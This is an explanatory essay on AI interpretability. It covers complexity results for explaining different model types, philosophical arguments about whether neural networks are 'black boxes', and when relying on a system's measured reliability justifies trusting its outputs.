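Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how much calculation it takes to answer exact questions about a single decision. They consider perceptrons, decision diagrams and multilayer networks. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. All the inputs and outputs are yes or no. Two of their questions are:

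- What is the smallest number of inputs one must change to reverse the output?
- What is the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?

Suppose a perceptron gives a loan applicant 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a long-standing address, and approves her if she has at least 6. An applicant with all four has 10 points. Losing any one of them would still leave her with at least 6, but losing both the job and the savings would leave her with 3, so at least two inputs must change to reverse the approval. The job and savings alone give her 7 points, and no single input gives her 6, so the smallest set of inputs that guarantees approval also contains two.

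A computer can find both answers by considering the largest weights first. With thirty inputs there are more than a billion possible applicants, but the computer only has to sort thirty weights. This shortcut doesn't work for a multilayer network, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

Barceló and colleagues also ask how many combinations of the remaining inputs lead to "yes" when we know only some of an applicant's details. The table shows how hard each of the three questions is. "Efficient" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

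| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that guarantees the output | Efficient | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of combinations that lead to "yes" | #P-complete | Efficient | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a solution is difficult. For example, confirming that a set of inputs guarantees a network's output requires ruling out every combination of the other inputs that would reverse it. #P-complete problems are the counting equivalent of NP-complete ones, and researchers believe they are even harder than Σ₂ᵖ-complete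 problems.

Multilayer networks are never easier to explain than perceptrons or decision diagrams. Whether perceptrons or decision diagrams are more interpretable depends on the question. They are about equally easy for finding the smallest change, perceptrons are easier for finding the smallest set that guarantees the output, and diagrams are easier for counting.

Finding the shortest reason for a decision is hard even for an ordinary decision tree, although developers can efficiently remove redundant conditions from a path. Suppose a tree approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. For an applicant with all three, "guarantor" is a shorter reason than "job and savings". Developers who remove conditions one at a time may still end up with "job and savings", because neither condition is enough without the other.

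The researchers also found some support for the idea that deeper networks are harder to explain. Among networks whose weights do not have too many digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, if a widely held mathematical assumption is true. In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the search for circuits inside networks, which is closer to what interpretability researchers do, and proved that many versions of it are also hard in the worst case.

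Worst-case results show that no method is fast for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to explain. A computer can almost instantly check all 1,024 input combinations for a network with ten yes-or-no inputs. The program that settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem solved an enormous instance of an NP-complete problem. A user may also be satisfied with a fairly short reason when the shortest is too hard to find.

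An efficient calculation also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the result. By this measure, a perceptron with 10,000 inputs is easy to explain, though the explanation might be a list of 4,000 inputs. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they do not claim that theirs is the right one. Their results therefore concern how hard it is to compute certain explanations, which is a different obstacle from the length of those explanations.

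### Whether there is a single mystery

Some writers on AI and law think the phrase "black-box problem" combines four problems. Opacity is not knowing how a system reached its output. Strangeness is the discomfort of seeing a machine make decisions, which people normally explain by someone's beliefs and wishes. Unpredictability means that nobody expected the output, and the problem of justification is that nobody has given acceptable reasons for it.

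They consider opacity the least serious of these, because researchers know more about how learning algorithms work than about how people decide. They imagine an extremely complex system that only adds numbers from 1 to 100 and has been right millions of times. Nobody would question it, they argue, because its answers are what people expect. A simpler reason not to worry about this system is that one could check all 10,000 possible sums.

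On this view, people will keep finding machine decisions strange. The decisions will also remain unpredictable, because people use these systems to find patterns they would have missed themselves. Justifying a decision is easier, because someone can supply good reasons afterward, as judges often do.

Separating the problems helps show what a remedy can achieve, since a good justification may satisfy an applicant without making the system less opaque. But the case against worrying about opacity depends on knowing that an algorithm looks for patterns. These writers concede that people may still not know which pattern the algorithm found, and a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs that information.

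Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, goes further in an essay for Communications of the ACM that replies to the claim that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". She argues that deep learning is a "white box" whose workings are fully known, and that it looks mysterious only because people try to force the results into familiar concepts. She sees no reason why a network that recognises dogs should have a unit for wet noses. People may not use the features they report either, since someone who mentions a dog's ears might have recognised it by its walk.

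This is a useful warning for research on images, but people can know how a network learns, and have all its weights, without knowing why it gave a particular answer. The search for familiar concepts has also had some success in language models. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found features for Texas and California and swapped them. Robin Hill could reply that language models learn from human writing, so finding human concepts in them is no surprise. That would make the search reasonable for chatbots, even if it is misguided for systems trained only on images.

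Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people are looking for rules that do not exist. Someone who follows a rule has to know how to apply it. If that required another rule, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point she must simply know how to use a word, from having seen examples. Developers also train networks on examples, because they could not write down rules for recognising a cat. Demichelis concludes that we cannot find the rule by which a network classifies something as a cat, and can only hope for partial interpretations.

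The regress argument seems too strong, because it would also mean that people can't understand the rule for carrying a 1, which they do. A network that learns from examples can also follow a rule that people can state. Nanda and colleagues' network learned to add from examples alone, and they could write down its formula. Demichelis is more convincing about words such as "cat", for which people have no exact rule. His conclusion is also milder than it first appears, because he reserves "explainability" for explanations with no ambiguity and still wants researchers to interpret systems that might discriminate.

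### Relying on a system without understanding it

A post on Crooked Timber points out that physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations even though some were inscrutable in practice. Durán and Formanek explain why this can be reasonable. They accept that people cannot examine every step of a simulation, but argue that a researcher is justified in believing its result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good cup of coffee, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck.

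People need some evidence that a process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of it:

- verification and validation, which test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations
- robustness analysis, which tests whether different models lead to the same result
- the record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts, which they consider weak on its own.

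They also want reasons to believe that these methods are themselves reliable, and admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

Their article is about computer simulations, and some of this evidence is unavailable for trained networks. A programmer can check a weather simulation against equations, but nobody has equations for the correct reply to most questions people ask a chatbot. Robustness analysis is also less informative when models make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

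Validation can still work well for a narrow task. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 randomly chosen scans and the program gets them all right. If its true error rate were 0.3 per cent, the probability of a perfect score would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent without knowing anything about the program's weights. But this confidence applies only to similar scans and the same version of the program. A new scanner or a software update could make the test irrelevant, much as changes in people's searches undermined Google Flu Trends.

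Oh and Jin agree that a model's reliability can justify believing its predictions, but not a claim about what causes the predicted outcome. They argue that even a perfectly accurate explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not justify such a claim, because the model may reach the right results through a different process from the one at work in the world. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but only because doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care. Treating them as low-risk and sending them home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team could read this rule in the model, but they needed to know how the hospital worked to see why acting on it would be dangerous.
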